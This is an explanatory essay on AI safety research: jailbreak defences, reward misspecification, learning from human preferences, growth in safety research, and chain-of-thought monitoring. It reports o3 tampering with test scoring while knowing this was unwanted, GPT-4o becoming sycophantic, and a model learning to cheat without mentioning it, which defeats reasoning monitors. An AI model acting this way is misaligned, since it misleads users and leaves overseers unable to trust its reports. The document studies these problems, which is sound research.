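With language models, the main concern became misuse. People try to get a chatbot to help with something its developer trained it to refuse by wording the request carefully, or they plant instructions in material that an agent will read. Some of the people working on this came from computer security. Movva and colleagues found that newcomers to LLM research in 2023 had previously published more papers on security than experienced language researchers had, and were more interested in privacy and adversarial risks.

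The formula above was much less useful for text. Two requests can mean the same thing while sharing hardly any words, so there is no natural choice of $\varepsilon$. There is also no single correct label, so somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. A model that refuses everything would pass a test of harmfulness but be useless, so researchers also have to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

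The rule that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them did carry over to language models. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences this way and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Seven years after the ICLR study, researchers were making much the same testing mistake with language models.

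### Rewards that miss the point

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This is an example of reward misspecification, because the designers wanted a boat that won races but rewarded points, which were easier to measure.

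Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem in language models. They let one large model stand in for human opinion and trained smaller reward models to imitate its scores. They then trained an LLM to please a small reward model and checked what the large one thought of the results. The large model's score $R$ roughly followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the LLM from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$ and then falls, although the small model's score keeps going up. Larger reward models delayed the fall. The experiment copies a useful feature of games, which is a true score that the researcher can see and the agent is not trained on.

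The checkable rewards used to train reasoning models have the same problem, although they seemed to avoid it. Passing a set of tests is only a stand-in for writing good code, and an agent can sometimes pass by tampering with the scoring. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a set of software tasks. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

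When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. Nobody could have discovered this by studying CoastRunners, because the boat agent had no way to represent its designers' wishes. Cheating is also harder to detect now. Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but an agent may write thousands of lines of code, so researchers now use other models to look for cheating.

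### Training from human preferences

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, looked for a way to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write a good reward. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program records short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher rewards to the behaviour that people prefer.
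4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn more of the predicted reward.

If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward at each moment, the reward model assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp\sum_{t}\hat r_t^{(1)}}{\exp\sum_{t}\hat r_t^{(1)}+\exp\sum_{t}\hat r_t^{(2)}}$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the totals for two clips are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is about 73%.

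A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games and fell well short on others. People had to keep comparing clips as the agent improved. In Pong, a reward model trained only on early clips produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

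OpenAI later applied the method to text, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used it for GPT-3's instruction training. The reward model learned from people's rankings with the formula above, comparing whole answers instead of clips. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the LLM, written $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

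for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. As in GRPO, the second term is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Atari agents started out knowing nothing, so they had little to lose. A pretrained LLM can already write, and without the penalty it may drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

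The comparison formula has even outlasted the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) noted that for the LLM that maximises the objective above,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The unknown term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. A developer can therefore substitute this expression into the comparison formula and train the LLM on people's choices without a separate reward model.

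Researchers did lose an independent check when they moved to chatbots. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues could compare their agent's results with the game's own score, but a conversation has no such score. Learning rewards from human preferences was meant to avoid misspecified rewards, but it can produce them when people prefer an answer because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

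### How much safety research has grown

Research on human preferences is now a large subject. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* covers 22 conferences, where the subject passed 200 papers a year by 2025. That was just over 1% of all papers counted for 2025, though the count for that year was incomplete. Safety and robustness had the steepest growth curves of any topics, in both papers and citations.

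*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the shares of machine learning papers that are about any area of safety. It used an LLM to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019.

| Year | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
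| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

If safety had kept its 2022 share of papers, it would have had about 118 in 2025. Conference growth therefore explains only about 70 of the 696 additional papers, and the rest reflect researchers giving safety a larger share of their attention.

Some of the increase may come from how safety research was defined. The classifier was meant to identify work on advanced AI and misaligned goals, and it found only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022. The three conferences almost certainly accepted more papers than that on adversarial examples alone, so the classifier probably counted much of the older image work as ordinary machine learning. A researcher who moved from fooling image classifiers to testing chatbots could therefore be counted as new to safety. Even so, adversarial robustness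 was the largest topic among the safety papers it found for those years, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Broader counts show slower growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts almost anything linked to safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles appeared from 2018 to 2023 and that the annual number roughly quadrupled, though safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. Later figures in ETO's *AI safety* show that output rose 66% in the United States and 365% in China between 2019 and 2024.

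#### Researchers and money

The number of safety specialists has grown much more slowly than the number of conference papers on safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The number working on non-technical safety, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. Several commenters objected that the estimate leaves out academics who work on safety outside these organisations. The conference data support this objection. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full texts, only 150 (16%) had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019.

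The list of organisations also shows the move between model families. All three groups listed under reinforcement learning safety date from 2016 to 2018, while 13 of the 15 listed under LLM safety date from 2020 or later.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half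 of the expected 2026 total, so its view of which models matter could influence much of the field.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps in a chain of thought, which gave safety researchers a new way to monitor them. A second model can read the chain of thought for signs that the first plans to cheat or cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

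In early 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. A monitor given only the model's actions caught about 60% of the cheating, and one also given its reasoning caught about 95%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

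A good monitor must also avoid flagging good behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides code for a score that multiplies the proportion of bad behaviour caught by the proportion of good behaviour passed. A monitor that catches 90% of bad behaviour and passes 80% of good behaviour scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model needs to write down its reasoning and does not disguise it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring an opportunity that might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Baker and colleagues had already found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it.

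Evidence from 2026 suggests that the property is weakening even without such mistakes. In March, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. By November the outlook was less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control, and that models which predict text better after pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

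The UK institute reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

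Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that encourages a model to include as much information as possible about its eventual output in its reasoning. The training never uses a monitor's verdicts, so the model does not learn to evade a particular monitor. It restored much of the lost monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made hard to read, and improved monitoring of undamaged models on three benchmarks. But companies would have to choose to use it, and nobody yet knows whether it will keep working on models that need written reasoning much less.

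### Follow the leading models or spread out

Safety researchers can concentrate on the models people use now, or reserve some effort for theory and other kinds of models, such as robot models, video generators and world models.

The best argument for following the leading models is that the results are useful immediately. A monitor can stop an agent that is running today, and a test before release can change what a company releases. Some problems also appear only in advanced models, as o3's answers to METR showed. Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform society within a few years. If so, the systems that do it will probably descend from current LLMs, and theory may not be ready by then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known group working on the theory of AI agents, wound down that research in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

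The case for spreading safety research across kinds of models is that the leading models have changed often since 2012 and new methods take a long time to develop. Christiano and colleagues published their work on Atari and simulated robots five years before ChatGPT, so it was ready to use on chatbots. A safety method for a future kind of model may need a similar head start. Visible reasoning, by contrast, may stop being useful even if the leading models stay in the same family, and it offers little help with a robot model that turns camera images directly into movements. An agent that plans with a world model may also store its plans as lists of numbers that nobody can read.

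Few specialists work on theory. In the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* list, the active groups under agent foundations and theoretical safety have about 12 of the 620 full-time researchers, or 2%, though the list misses many academics. Funders have begun to pay for more theoretical work. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, and $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety. The UK institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes grants in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and warns that "methods that work for today's models may not hold up tomorrow". The programme received more than 800 applications, which suggests that many researchers are willing to do this work.

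Both sides can cite Christiano's work. It followed the leading models of 2017, which were game-playing agents, but its main use turned out to be in another kind of model. It transferred because it assumed only that a person could say which of two results was better, whether a robot or a chatbot had produced them. By contrast, the limit on changes to pixels assumed that the input was a picture, and monitoring assumes that a model reasons in text.

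If powerful AI is only a few years away, it makes sense for most safety researchers to study LLMs. But 2% for theory looks too low when the field's most promising monitoring method may be becoming less effective, especially now that funding is growing faster than the number of specialists. Researchers who stay with LLMs could also occasionally test their methods on a robot model or a world model, which would reveal hidden assumptions before the field moves to another family of models.
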